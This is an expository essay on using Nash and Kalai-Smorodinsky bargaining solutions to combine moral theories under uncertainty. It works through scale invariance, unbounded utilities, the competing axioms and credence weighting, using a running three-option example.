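# Scale invariance and unbounded utilities in bargaining solutions for aggregating values

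## How can bargaining theory combine several sets of values into one choice?

Bargaining theory is a branch of game theory that studies how parties who want different things can settle on one agreement when several agreements would leave all of them better off. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gave the field its standard mathematical form and proposed a rule for choosing among the agreements. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derived another rule from a different set of axioms. Economists use both rules to study wages, trade and the division of profits.

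The same mathematics can combine sets of values when a person is unsure which of several moral theories is true, or when the members of a group have conflicting aims. Imagine that a delegate represents each set of values, that the delegates bargain, and that the person or group carries out whatever they agree. Neither rule needs a common scale for comparing the strength of different delegates' preferences. Both satisfy an axiom called scale invariance, which requires that changing the zero or unit of a delegate's utility scale not change the option chosen. However, some sets of values place no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be, and it is not obvious how much influence their delegates would have.

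### From voting to bargaining

The imagined delegates come from the "moral parliament", an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed with his colleague Toby Ord and described in a short blog post, *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009). A person gives each moral theory a probability, and each theory gets delegates in a parliament in proportion to that probability. The delegates negotiate and then vote. In Bostrom's example, a person gives 10% to total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare, and 90% to moral egoism, on which one should pursue one's own interests. The egoist delegates would get their way on most matters, but the utilitarian delegates could give up influence on those matters in return for concessions where they think most is at stake. The person might then donate part of their income to reducing existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

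Under ordinary majority voting, if 90 of 100 delegates were egoists, they would have no reason to concede anything. Bostrom and Ord therefore have the delegates believe that each option will win with a probability equal to its share of the votes, which makes every vote worth bargaining for. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins.

Newberry and Ord (2021) later set the idea out more formally in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, but still gave no procedure for calculating what the delegates would agree on. In one of their examples, Kira is choosing dinner and divides her probability among four moral views (40%, 30%, 10% and 20%). The largest bloc favours the pork pie, but the other three strongly oppose it. One small bloc strongly opposes the linguine with clams. Nobody strongly opposes the lentil curry, although few delegates would put it first. Newberry and Ord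 think the curry is the most plausible outcome. That seems right, but they are judging how negotiations would go rather than applying a stated rule.

In 2014 users of the online forum LessWrong tried to make the parliament precise in a joint discussion, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. One participant saw good-faith bargaining as the core of the idea and suggested starting from models of bargaining instead of voting, with the Nash solution as the first candidate. Another comment shows why the delegates need more than a ranking of the options. Suppose theory 1 ranks B above C above A, and theory 2 ranks A above C above B. If C is 99% as good as each theory's favourite, C is the obvious compromise. If C is only 1% better than each theory's worst option, both theories do better with a coin toss between A and B. The rankings are the same in both cases,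 so a procedure based only on rankings cannot distinguish them.

### The formal model

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, worked out the bargaining version in detail. They wanted an alternative to maximising expected choiceworthiness, which means choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted sum of the theories' values. That rule needs a common scale for the theories, and many philosophers doubt that one exists. (Their 2019 draft tentatively judges bargaining inferior to at least one version of the rule. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves the comparison open.)

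Their model has a list of theories, a utility function for each, a credence in each (the probability that the person gives it), a set of options, and a point from which to measure gains. The utilities are the kind John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced, which represent preferences over lotteries. One such scale assigns 0 to a delegate's worst option and 1 to its best. The delegate considers any option in between exactly as good as some lottery between the best and worst options, and the option's utility is the probability of the best option in that lottery. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary because, as Nash notes, if u represents someone's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a.

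The comment in the LessWrong discussion also supplies a third case, which will serve as the running example.

| Option | Utility for delegate 1 | Utility for delegate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Delegate 1 thus regards C as exactly as good as a 90% chance of B and a 10% chance of A. Delegate 2 regards C as exactly as good as a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B. Each delegate compares C with A and B by their own standard, so these percentages don't show that delegate 1 likes C more than delegate 2 does.

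The **feasible set** contains every combination of expected utilities that the delegates can reach by choosing an option or a lottery over options. On a graph with one delegate's utility on each axis, A, B and C are the corners of a triangle, and lotteries fill in the rest. The **Pareto frontier** is the part of the feasible set where no delegate can gain unless another loses. Here it consists of the edges from A to C and from C to B. An even lottery between A and B gives (0.5, 0.5) and lies inside the frontier, because some lotteries between A and C are better for both delegates.

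The **disagreement point** gives the utilities from which each delegate's gains are measured. In a wage negotiation, it is what happens if the talks fail. Moral theories do not actually negotiate, so no fact settles what would happen without agreement, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates without committing to one. In the running example it is (0, 0), as if failure to agree would leave each delegate with an outcome as bad as its worst option. Adding that outcome to the feasible set as a fourth corner does not change the frontier. In *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, Roth (1977) states the classical two-person problem using only these two objects, a set of attainable utilities and a status quo point within it.

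The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also uses the **ideal point**, which lists the highest utility each delegate could get while no other delegate falls below the disagreement point. Delegate 1 could get a utility of 1 from option B and delegate 2 could get a utility of 1 from option A, so the ideal point is (1, 1), which no lottery reaches.

The model requires every delegate to evaluate lotteries by expected utility, so it excludes moral theories that have cyclical preferences or that judge a lottery by its worst possible result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge this and point out that maximising expected choiceworthiness has the same limitation.

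### Two solutions

Write u₁ and u₂ for the delegates' expected utilities, d₁ and d₂ for their utilities at the disagreement point, and m₁ and m₂ for their utilities at the ideal point. The **Nash solution** is the feasible point that maximises the product of the gains,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

among points where neither delegate falls below the disagreement point. (Without that condition two losses could multiply to a large positive number.)

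A lottery that gives C with probability q and A otherwise has expected utilities of 0.9q for delegate 1 and 1 − 0.6q for delegate 2. The product 0.9q(1 − 0.6q) is greatest at q = 5/6. The Nash solution is therefore C with probability 5/6 and A with probability 1/6, which gives expected utilities of (0.75, 0.5) and a product of 0.375. Choosing C for certain gives a product of 0.36, and no lottery between C and B gives a higher product than C alone.

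At the Nash solution, a small move along the frontier raises one delegate's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. For example, shifting one percentage point of probability from A to C raises delegate 1's gain of 0.75 by 0.009 and lowers delegate 2's gain of 0.5 by 0.006, and both changes are 1.2%.

The **Kalai-Smorodinsky solution** is the efficient point at which every delegate gets the same fraction of its greatest possible gain:

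(u₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂).

On the graph, the solution is the point where a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point meets the frontier. In the example, both delegates' greatest gains are 1, so the condition is u₁ = u₂. Setting 0.9q equal to 1 − 0.6q gives q = 2/3. The solution is therefore C with probability 2/3 and A with probability 1/3, which gives each delegate an expected utility of 0.6.

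Delegate 2 does better under Kalai-Smorodinsky than under Nash (0.6 against 0.5), and delegate 1 does worse (0.6 against 0.75). Along the edge from A to C, delegate 1 gains 1.5 units of utility for each unit delegate 2 gives up. Because this rate is favourable, the Nash product is highest at a point closer to C. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution keeps the two fractions equal whatever the rate.

Both answers are lotteries. Someone following the Nash solution would roll a die and choose A on a six and C on anything else. If the options are ways of spending a budget, dividing the money may give every delegate the same expected utility as the lottery, in which case the two are equally good under the model. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a weakness of the approach, because people who want to split a donation are not generally as happy to toss a coin for the whole sum.

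With more than two delegates, the Nash solution maximizes the product of all their gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is harder to extend, because an efficient point that gives every delegate the same fraction of its maximum gain may not exist. Suppose there are two options, worth (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) to three delegates, with disagreement at (0, 0, 0). Delegate 3 gets its maximum from either option, but delegates 1 and 2 have to share a total of 1, so no efficient lottery gives all three the same fraction. A common fix is to make the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. In this example, that gives an even lottery between the two options, with utilities of (0.5, 0.5, 1).

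### How credence enters

The two delegates have counted equally up to this point, which suits a person who finds both theories equally likely. For unequal credences Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the credence in each theory as the exponent on its gain. With credence p in theory 1 and 1 − p in theory 2, the weighted Nash solution maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p × (u₂ − d₂)^(1−p),

and further theories add further factors of the same form. Taking logarithms gives an equivalent rule: maximise the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. Applied to the running example, the rule gives these results.

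| Credence in theory 1 | Weighted Nash solution | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | C with probability 1/3, A with 2/3 | (0.30, 0.80) |
| 50% | C with probability 5/6, A with 1/6 | (0.75, 0.50) |
| 60% to 90% | C for certain | (0.90, 0.40) |
| 95% | C with probability 1/2, B with 1/2 | (0.95, 0.20) |

Higher credence in a theory never makes the outcome worse by that theory's standards, but over a wide range it makes no difference, because C is a corner of the frontier and remains the solution under moderate changes in the weights. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a symmetrical example in which the compromise is worth 0.7 to each side and is chosen at any credence between 0.3 and 0.7. If C were not available, the solution would choose B with probability p and A with probability 1 − p.

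The exponents also ensure that the result doesn't depend on how finely one divides the theories. Suppose someone with 50% credence in theory 1 decides that it is two theories, identical in every respect relevant to the choice, and gives each 25%. Both have the same gain x, and x^0.25 × x^0.25 = x^0.5, so the product is unchanged. Rules without this property can lead to bad choices. Newberry and Ord consider a person with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten variants, and 10% in egoism. If that person follows the single most probable theory, they will act as an egoist, since each variant of utilitarianism has only 9%.

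Giving each theory delegates in proportion to its credence is equivalent to using the credences as exponents in the Nash product. If theory 1 has two delegates and theory 2 has one, the ordinary Nash product over all three is u₁ × u₁ × u₂ (with disagreement at zero). The option that maximizes it also maximizes u₁^(2/3) × u₂^(1/3), the product for credences of 2/3 and 1/3.

Adding identical delegates does not change the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Ninety-five delegates for theory 1 and five for theory 2 would all get the same fraction of their greatest possible gain, and the result would still be (0.6, 0.6). This is harmless if the extra delegates are only copies, but if their number represents credence, the solution gives a theory with 5% credence as much as a theory with 95%. Credence therefore has to be added in some other way, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't offer one because they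 left Kalai-Smorodinsky outside the scope of their paper.

One option is to make the fractions proportional to the credences. With 80% credence in theory 1, its delegate would get four times delegate 2's fraction, which leads to about (0.94, 0.24). However, the result depends on whether a theory is counted once or as several copies. If theory 1 is split into two copies at 40% each, each copy gets only twice delegate 2's fraction, and the result changes to about (0.86, 0.43). To avoid this, one would have to merge identical theories before starting, which requires deciding which theories are identical.

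Theories can also bargain on equal terms, with credence used only to set the disagreement point. A participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* proposed that, without a trade, each theory's favourite option is chosen with a probability equal to the credence in that theory. At 80% credence in theory 1, this random-dictator point is (0.8, 0.2), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution from there is about (0.90, 0.38). Splitting a theory into copies does no harm here, since it does not change the probability that the theory's favourite option is chosen.

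The Nash solution can also account for credence this way, and the result may differ from the one given by exponents. The participants tried a case in which the attainable utilities fill a quarter circle of radius 1 and theory 1 has 90% credence. Equal Nash bargaining with disagreement at (0.9, 0.1) gives about (0.96, 0.29). For exponents of nine and one, with disagreement at (0, 0), a commenter reported (0.98, 0.16) and concluded that exponents give the less probable theory less utility. The maximum is actually at about (0.95, 0.32), so exponents give that theory slightly more utility in this case.

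Combining the two methods counts credence twice, once in the exponents and once in the random-dictator disagreement point. Greaves's lecture slides, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, combine them this way. In the running example at 80% credence, this changes the result from (0.90, 0.40) to (0.92, 0.32). The slides give no separate argument for using credence in both places.

In another approach, from Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), each theory is represented by an agent who receives a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in that theory. The agents then bargain from those shares. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend a bargaining approach based on the same intuition of proportionality.

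None of these weights helps with a theory on which all outcomes are equally good. Its delegate cannot gain anything, so its factor in the Nash product is zero whatever the others agree on. Any credence in such a theory, however small, therefore makes all options tie. Greaves lists this among the open problems and calls it "bad". The problem hardly arises in ordinary bargaining, since Nash considered only cases in which both parties could gain.

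### Unbounded functions and unbounded sets

When discussing insatiable preferences, it is easy to confuse an unbounded utility function with an unbounded feasible set. A utility function assigns a number to every conceivable outcome, and it is unbounded above if those numbers have no upper limit. A feasible set contains only the expected utilities that the delegates can reach with the available options. A delegate may therefore have an unbounded utility function and still face a bounded feasible set.

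Suppose a delegate for total utilitarianism values each additional happy life at 1, however many there already are. Its utility function is unbounded above. If the decision is how to spend a fixed budget that can support at most 1,000 such lives, the delegate can get a utility of at most 1,000, even though it would value a world with a billion more lives far more. Scale invariance lets us divide its utilities by 1,000, so that its attainable utilities run from 0 to 1, like those in the running example. Doubling the budget would only raise the limit to 2,000.

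If a delegate's utility function never goes above 1, no option or lottery can give it more than 1. An unbounded feasible set therefore requires an unbounded utility function, along with options whose possible utilities have no upper limit. For example, there might be an option worth n for every whole number n, or a single gamble that gives a utility of 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on without end, which has no finite expected utility. Since a single gamble can make the set unbounded, a fixed budget guarantees a bounded set only if the results it could bring about are also limited.

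The standard theory excludes these cases by assumption. Nash required the feasible set to be compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its edges, which guarantees that the product of gains reaches a maximum in the set. A bounded set that lacks some of its edges may have no best option. For example, if the available options were worth 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on to both delegates, none would exceed 1, but each would be worse than the next. If one delegate's possible gain had no upper limit, the ideal point would have no finite value for that delegate, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky fraction would be undefined.

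If utilities have no lower limit, the size of the possible losses matters mainly when it affects the disagreement point. Both solutions consider only points where every delegate does at least as well as at the disagreement point, so an option worth minus one million to delegate 2 can be part of an agreement only as an unlikely outcome of a lottery.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt likewise assume that the feasible set is "bounded and convex". A convex set includes every lottery between its points. They do not require the theories' utility functions to be bounded, so their model can accommodate a total utilitarian with a finite budget, but not a choice in which the expected number of happy lives has no upper limit.

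## What does scale invariance require, and what does it ignore?

**Scale invariance** requires a bargaining solution to pick the same option, or the same lottery over options, if we replace each delegate's utility function u with au + b and its disagreement utility d with ad + b. Here a is any positive number and b is any number, and both may differ between delegates.

In the running example, multiplying all of delegate 2's utilities by 1,000 gives the following.

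| Option | Utility for delegate 1 | Utility for delegate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1,000 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 400 |

If the delegates choose C with probability q and A otherwise, the Nash product is 0.9q × (1,000 − 600q). This is 1,000 times the old product at every value of q, so the maximum is still at q = 5/6. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, delegate 2's greatest possible gain rises from 1 to 1,000, but the fraction of that gain it receives is still 1 − 0.6q, so the solution stays at q = 2/3. A rule that added up the utilities would not be scale invariant. Before the change, it would choose C, with a total of 1.3 against 1 each for A and B. Afterwards, it would choose A, with a total of 1,000 against 400.9 for C.

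The disagreement point has to move with the utilities. Suppose delegate 1 adds 1 to its utilities for A, B and C. If its disagreement utility also rises from 0 to 1, its gains stay the same. If its disagreement utility stays at 0, the bargaining situation has changed, because failing to agree is now worse for delegate 1 than any of the options. The Nash solution then chooses C with a probability of only 5/18, or about 28%.

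The axiom covers only changes of the form au + b. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, imagines the European Union negotiating with a candidate country over t, the tariff between 0 and 1 that the country will charge on EU goods. If the EU's utility is 1 − t and the country's is t, and each gets 0 if talks fail, the Nash solution is a tariff of 1/2. Doubling the EU's utility leaves the tariff at 1/2, but replacing the country's utility with the square root of t lowers it to 1/3. The square root preserves the country's ranking of tariffs but makes it more averse to risk. It would now accept a guaranteed tariff of 0.25 in place of an even chance of 1 or 0, whereas before it would have required 0.5. Because its preferences over lotteries have changed, the solution may change too.

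In Nash's model, two negotiations with the same feasible set and disagreement point are the same problem, whatever they are about. Scale invariance extends this to negotiations that differ only in the units used to measure each delegate's utility. A, B and C could be three dinners or three policies on which thousands of lives depend, and the solution would be the same if the delegates had the same attitudes to lotteries over them. The size of one delegate's stake compared with another's therefore doesn't affect the solution, but how much a delegate cares about one issue compared with another can affect it when the delegates settle several issues together.

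### Why Nash's axioms lead to the product

Nash assumed scale invariance without listing it as a separate axiom. He set each party's utility at disagreement to zero, noted that this still left the unit undetermined, and took the solution to be independent of that unit. Later authors state the condition explicitly, along with three others.

- **Efficiency:** the solution lies on the Pareto frontier.
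- **Symmetry:** if swapping the two delegates leaves the feasible set and the disagreement point as they were, both delegates get the same utility.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if the feasible set shrinks but still contains the solution, the solution stays the same.

Only the Nash solution satisfies all four axioms. Nash's proof encloses the feasible set in a square, but Kıbrıs uses a triangle, which makes the proof easier to follow with the running example.

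1. Choose units in which the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the point with the highest product is (1, 1). Scale invariance allows this. In the example, the Nash point is (0.75, 0.5), so divide delegate 1's utilities by 0.75 and delegate 2's by 0.5. A becomes (0, 2), B becomes about (1.33, 0), and C becomes (1.2, 0.8).
2. No feasible point now has utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, the delegates could give that point a small probability and (1, 1) the rest, and the product would be slightly more than 1. But 1 is already the highest product. The feasible set therefore fits inside the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2).
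3. Suppose the delegates could reach every point in the triangle. The triangle is symmetric, so both would get the same utility, and the only efficient point with equal utilities is (1, 1).
4. The actual feasible set is smaller than the triangle but contains (1, 1). By independence, (1, 1) is the solution there as well.
5. Return to the original units, where (1, 1) is the Nash point (0.75, 0.5).

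If some options are worse for a delegate than disagreement, the triangle has to extend further down and to the left. A large enough triangle exists because the feasible set is bounded.

In the rescaled example, (1, 1) gives the delegates equal gains, and no other point has a higher total. The Nash solution thus in effect equates 0.75 units of delegate 1's original utility with 0.5 units of delegate 2's. This exchange rate depends only on the feasible set and the disagreement point, so a new option could change it even if neither delegate's preferences changed.

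Symmetry is the axiom to give up if the theories have unequal credences. According to Kıbrıs, the solutions that satisfy the other three axioms are the weighted Nash solutions. These are still scale invariant because multiplying delegate 2's utilities by 1,000 multiplies every weighted product by the same constant.

### Independence or monotonicity

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed of Nash's axioms. Suppose the options are A, worth (0, 1); B, worth (1, 0); and a compromise E, worth (0.7, 0.7), with disagreement at (0, 0). The Nash solution is E, with a product of 0.49. If another option F, worth (0.8, 0.65), becomes available, the Nash solution moves to F, with a product of 0.52.

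Delegate 2 has dropped from 0.7 to 0.65, although F only improved what delegate 2 could get. For example, if delegate 1 gets 0.8, the most delegate 2 can get has risen from about 0.47 to 0.65. This objection comes from Kalai and Smorodinsky, and Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017) illustrate it with the same two outcomes in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with an axiom called individual monotonicity. Suppose the feasible set expands so that delegate 1's highest possible utility stays the same, but for each utility delegate 1 might get, delegate 2 can get at least as much as before. Then delegate 2 must not end up worse off, and the same holds with the roles exchanged. Roth, in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, points out that for two parties it is enough to require that nobody loses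 when the feasible set expands and the ideal point doesn't move. Together with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, this weaker condition leaves only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

The proof also begins by rescaling, but it builds a smaller symmetric set inside the feasible set instead of a larger one around it.

1. Choose units in which the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). The running example already has these units.
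2. Find the point on the frontier where both utilities are equal. In the example it is (0.6, 0.6).
3. Draw the four-sided set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0, 1). It lies inside the feasible set, since B is (1, 0) and A is (0, 1). For other problems, this step assumes that a delegate can discard utility, so that if (1, 0.3) is feasible, (1, 0) is too.
4. The smaller set is symmetric, so its solution is (0.6, 0.6).
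5. Now expand it to the full feasible set, which also contains C. The ideal point is still (1, 1), so by monotonicity both delegates get at least 0.6. No other feasible point gives both of them that much, and (0.6, 0.6) is the solution.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution avoids the problem with option F, since it gives (0.7, 0.7) both before and after F is added. But it violates independence, because removing an option it never chooses can change the result. In the running example, it never chooses B. Removing B leaves the chosen lottery available but lowers delegate 1's highest possible utility from 1 to 0.9. Equalising the fractions then gives C a probability of 5/8 instead of 2/3, which changes the expected utilities from (0.6, 0.6) to about (0.56, 0.63), so delegate 1 is worse off. The Nash solution stays the same when B is removed.

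Nash defended independence by imagining that the parties restrict their own negotiations. If they would consider a bargain fair when many alternatives are available, they should be willing to agree in advance not to pursue some of the others. The economist William Thomson replied that the lost alternatives may all have been good for the same party, in which case it is unclear why the compromise shouldn't become worse for that party. Both arguments have some force, but when the delegates represent moral theories, independence has the practical advantage that a person can leave out far-fetched options that would not be chosen, without first checking whether one of them is some theory's ideal.

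Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* explains that, among efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant solutions, only Nash's satisfies independence and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies monotonicity. No solution can therefore have all five properties.

### Three or more delegates

Nash's theorem extends to any number of delegates, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's does not. Roth proved that with three or more delegates, no solution satisfies all three of efficiency, symmetry and the weaker form of monotonicity.

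The proof uses the earlier example of two options worth (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) to three delegates. Every efficient lottery gives delegate 3 a utility of 1. The proof then enlarges the feasible set to include every point where all utilities are between 0 and 1 and sum to at most 2. This larger set is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry give each delegate 2/3. The ideal point is (1, 1, 1) in both cases, so monotonicity requires that no delegate lose utility, but delegate 3 falls from 1 to 2/3. The argument does not use scale invariance, so giving it up would not remove the conflict between efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity.

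With only the two original options and disagreement, the equal-fractions formula picks the disagreement point, because delegate 3's utility is always the sum of the other two, and three equal numbers can satisfy this only if they are all zero. If delegates can discard utility, the formula gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) instead. No feasible point is then better for all three delegates, but delegate 3 gives up half its utility and nobody benefits. If delegate 3 represented a moral theory, this would mean making the world worse by that theory's standards just to equalize the fractions.

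The lexicographic extension, which raises the smallest fraction first, avoids this waste. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, showed that it is the only solution satisfying efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and two restricted axioms. The restricted axioms are independence of alternatives other than those that determine the ideal point, and individual monotonicity limited to comparable feasible sets. Roth's result does not apply because monotonicity is limited in this way.

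### Does the unit carry any information?

The argument for scale invariance is that a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility represents only preferences over lotteries. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, delegate 1's utility for C would be 900 instead of 0.9, but the delegate would make the same choices between lotteries, so those choices can't show which scale is right. If the solution depended on the unit, somebody would have to pick one, and they could favour a theory by writing its utilities in larger numbers.

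Scale invariance requires the solution to stay the same when each delegate changes its unit of utility separately. The solution therefore can't use any comparison of strength of preference between delegates, even a correct one, if one exists. Kapeller and Steinerberger compare a change of scale to weighing a cake in pounds instead of kilograms. But pounds and kilograms have a fixed conversion rate, so two people using different units can still compare their slices, whereas delegates' utilities have no agreed rate.

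Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, shows how scale invariance can lower the total gain. Two people bargain over a single indivisible item, which one values at $100 and the other at $50. Peitler thinks it reasonable to give it to the person who values it more, but scale invariance requires treating the case like one in which both value it at $50. Under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, a coin toss decides who gets it. The expected gains are $50 and $25, a total of $75, whereas giving the item to the first person would produce $100.

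The example is less damaging if the two people can pay each other. The first could take the item and pay the second $50, which leaves both with a gain of $50. This is the Nash solution when payments are possible. Nash discussed the general case, in which the parties use money as a common medium of exchange and make equal profits. The dollar amounts affect the solution here, even under scale invariance, because the possible payments are part of the feasible set. The objection is strongest when no such payments are possible but the units are still meaningful.

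Even then, it isn't clear that a greater willingness to pay should count for more. A rich person may offer $100 for something that matters more to a poor person who can only offer $50. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, suggests reading scale invariance as a principle of fairness. If two people divide a cake, how much one person is willing to pay should not affect the other's share. On this reading, comparisons between people's utilities should not count, even if the utilities are perfectly comparable.

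He offers a second reading, in which each party may lose its share after the bargaining. A known risk of loss multiplies all of a party's possible gains by the same factor, so under scale invariance the risk doesn't affect the division. This is more troubling when the parties are moral theories with a shared budget. Suppose every project that theory 2 recommends has only a 1% chance of achieving anything. Its delegate would get the same share of the money as if all the projects were certain to succeed. Someone who thinks money should go where it is likely to do good has a reason to reject scale invariance, provided they can compare the theories' gains.

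### What dropping the axiom makes possible

In *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, Kalai (1977) compared utilities between people. A proportional solution fixes the ratio of the parties' gains in advance and gives them the largest gains in that ratio that the feasible set allows. When the ratio is one to one, this is the egalitarian solution, which equalises the gains themselves instead of the Kalai-Smorodinsky fractions.

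In the running example with its original units, the egalitarian solution is (0.6, 0.6), the same as Kalai-Smorodinsky. Multiplying delegate 2's utilities by 1,000 makes the egalitarian solution choose B with about 99.75% probability and C otherwise. Each delegate then gains almost 1, but delegate 2's gain is only about 0.001 on its old scale. A proportional solution is therefore usable only if someone can first say how many units of one delegate's utility are equivalent to one unit of the other's.

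In return, the egalitarian solution satisfies both independence and monotonicity, as Rachmilevitch notes. It stays at (0.6, 0.6) when B disappears from the running example, and at (0.7, 0.7) when F joins A, B and E. However, its efficiency is weaker, because it guarantees only that no other feasible point is better for everyone. One delegate may therefore miss a gain that would leave the others no worse off.

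Peitler's verdict that the first person should get the item for certain requires maximising the total gain, not just dropping scale invariance. Equalising expected gains in dollars also drops the axiom, but if nobody can make payments, it gives the item to the first person with probability 1/3 and to the second, who values it less, with probability 2/3, for an expected gain of $33.33 each. Peitler drops scale invariance to maximise the total only where the scale has a meaning of its own. For ordinary lottery-based utilities he keeps it and argues for relative utilitarianism, which rescales each party's utilities to run from 0 at disagreement to 1 at its best option and then adds them.

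### Recent axiomatic work

Rachmilevitch (2023) connects the Nash solution, which does not compare utilities between delegates, with two solutions that do. It reports that the Nash point always lies on the frontier between the point with the highest total utility and the point with equal gains. In the running example, the Nash point (0.75, 0.5) lies between C, which has the highest total, and (0.6, 0.6), which has equal gains. Multiplying delegate 2's utilities by 1,000 moves the highest total to A and equal gains almost to B, but the Nash solution selects the same outcome, which still lies between them. Someone who believes that a correct rate of exchange between the delegates' utilities exists, but has no idea what it is, can therefore regard Nash as a compromise between maximizing the total and equalizing gains, whatever the rate is.

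Rachmilevitch (2012) turns this into a guarantee that each party gets at least the smaller of what it would get from the highest total and what it would get from equal gains. For two parties, Nash's solution is the only continuous, scale-invariant one that always provides this guarantee. For three or more, no scale-invariant solution does, so a person with three moral theories cannot have both scale invariance and the guarantee.

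Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, keep scale invariance but allow a solution to select several outcomes instead of a single best one. They object to a version of the independence axiom that requires outcomes selected together from a smaller set to be selected together, or not at all, from a larger one. Suppose an equal outcome and an unequal one with a higher total are both selected because neither is clearly better. Then a second equal outcome becomes available, and it is better for everyone than the first. It seems sensible to select the new outcome and the unequal one and drop the old equal one, but the axiom forbids this.

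Replacing it with weaker axioms, they obtain a family of solutions that compare outcomes by the differences in the logarithms of the delegates' gains. These solutions are scale invariant because multiplying a delegate's utilities by 1,000 adds the same amount to each of its logarithms, which leaves the differences unchanged. The ordinary Nash solution counts a change as an improvement if the differences add up to more than zero. Other members of the family use stricter tests, and the strictest accepts a change only if every delegate gains. It therefore selects every outcome that no alternative improves on for everyone, so scale invariance alone narrows the choice only a little.

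A rule between these extremes counts a change as an improvement only if it increases each of several weighted Nash products. This would suit someone who cannot settle on a precise credence. In the running example, suppose a person's credence in theory 1 is between 20% and 50%. If the rule uses every credence in that range, the acceptable lotteries are exactly those between the weighted Nash solutions for 20% and 50%.

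## Do stronger preferences bring more bargaining power?

Whether stronger preferences bring more bargaining power depends on how they are stronger. If one delegate's utilities are larger numbers than another's, the difference has no effect under the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, because both are scale invariant. If a delegate cares much more about one issue than about the others under negotiation, that can change the result. If its utility keeps rising as it gets more of something, while another delegate's levels off, the difference matters mainly when the delegates divide a resource.

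An example from Kaczmarek and colleagues helps separate the first two. Jane is giving away her savings and is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is gravely wrong. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception or bed nets against malaria. If f, c and m are the fractions of the money each receives, the utilities are 10f − 10c + 3m for the utilitarian delegate and −10f + 10c + 3m for the anti-natalist. Without an agreement, each delegate spends half the money on its favourite option, the effects cancel out, and both get 0. Under the Nash solution, all the money goes to bed nets and each delegate gets 3.

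If all the anti-natalist's utilities are ten times larger, the money still goes to bed nets, because of scale invariance. But if only its concern about births grows tenfold, its utility becomes −100f + 100c + 3m. When a fraction c goes to contraception and the rest to bed nets, the product is (3 − 13c)(3 + 97c), which is greatest when c is about 0.10, so contraception now gets about 10% of the money. This is because bed nets are now worth only 3% as much to the anti-natalist as its favourite option, down from 30%, which makes them a poorer compromise by its own standards.

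Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this an intratheoretic difference in stakes. A choice is more important than a typical choice under one theory, and to a greater degree than under the other. Each theory's own utilities are enough to establish this.

### Two opposed options

If the delegates face a single choice between two options, neither has another issue on which to make concessions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the size of the stakes then makes no difference if the disagreement point is the **anti-utopia point**, which lists each delegate's lowest utility over the available options.

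Suppose delegate 1 prefers A to B by an amount s₁, and delegate 2 prefers B to A by an amount s₂. Delegate 1's lowest utility comes from B and delegate 2's from A. A lottery that gives A with probability q therefore produces gains of q × s₁ and (1 − q) × s₂. With credence p in theory 1, the weighted Nash product is

(q × s₁)^p × ((1 − q) × s₂)^(1−p) = s₁^p × s₂^(1−p) × q^p × (1 − q)^(1−p).

The stakes appear only in the factor s₁^p × s₂^(1−p), which is the same for every lottery. The best q therefore maximizes the logarithm of the remaining factor, p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the maximum is at q = p. Each option gets a probability equal to the credence in the theory that favours it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does not depend on the stakes either. It equates the fractions q and 1 − q, which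 gives an even lottery.

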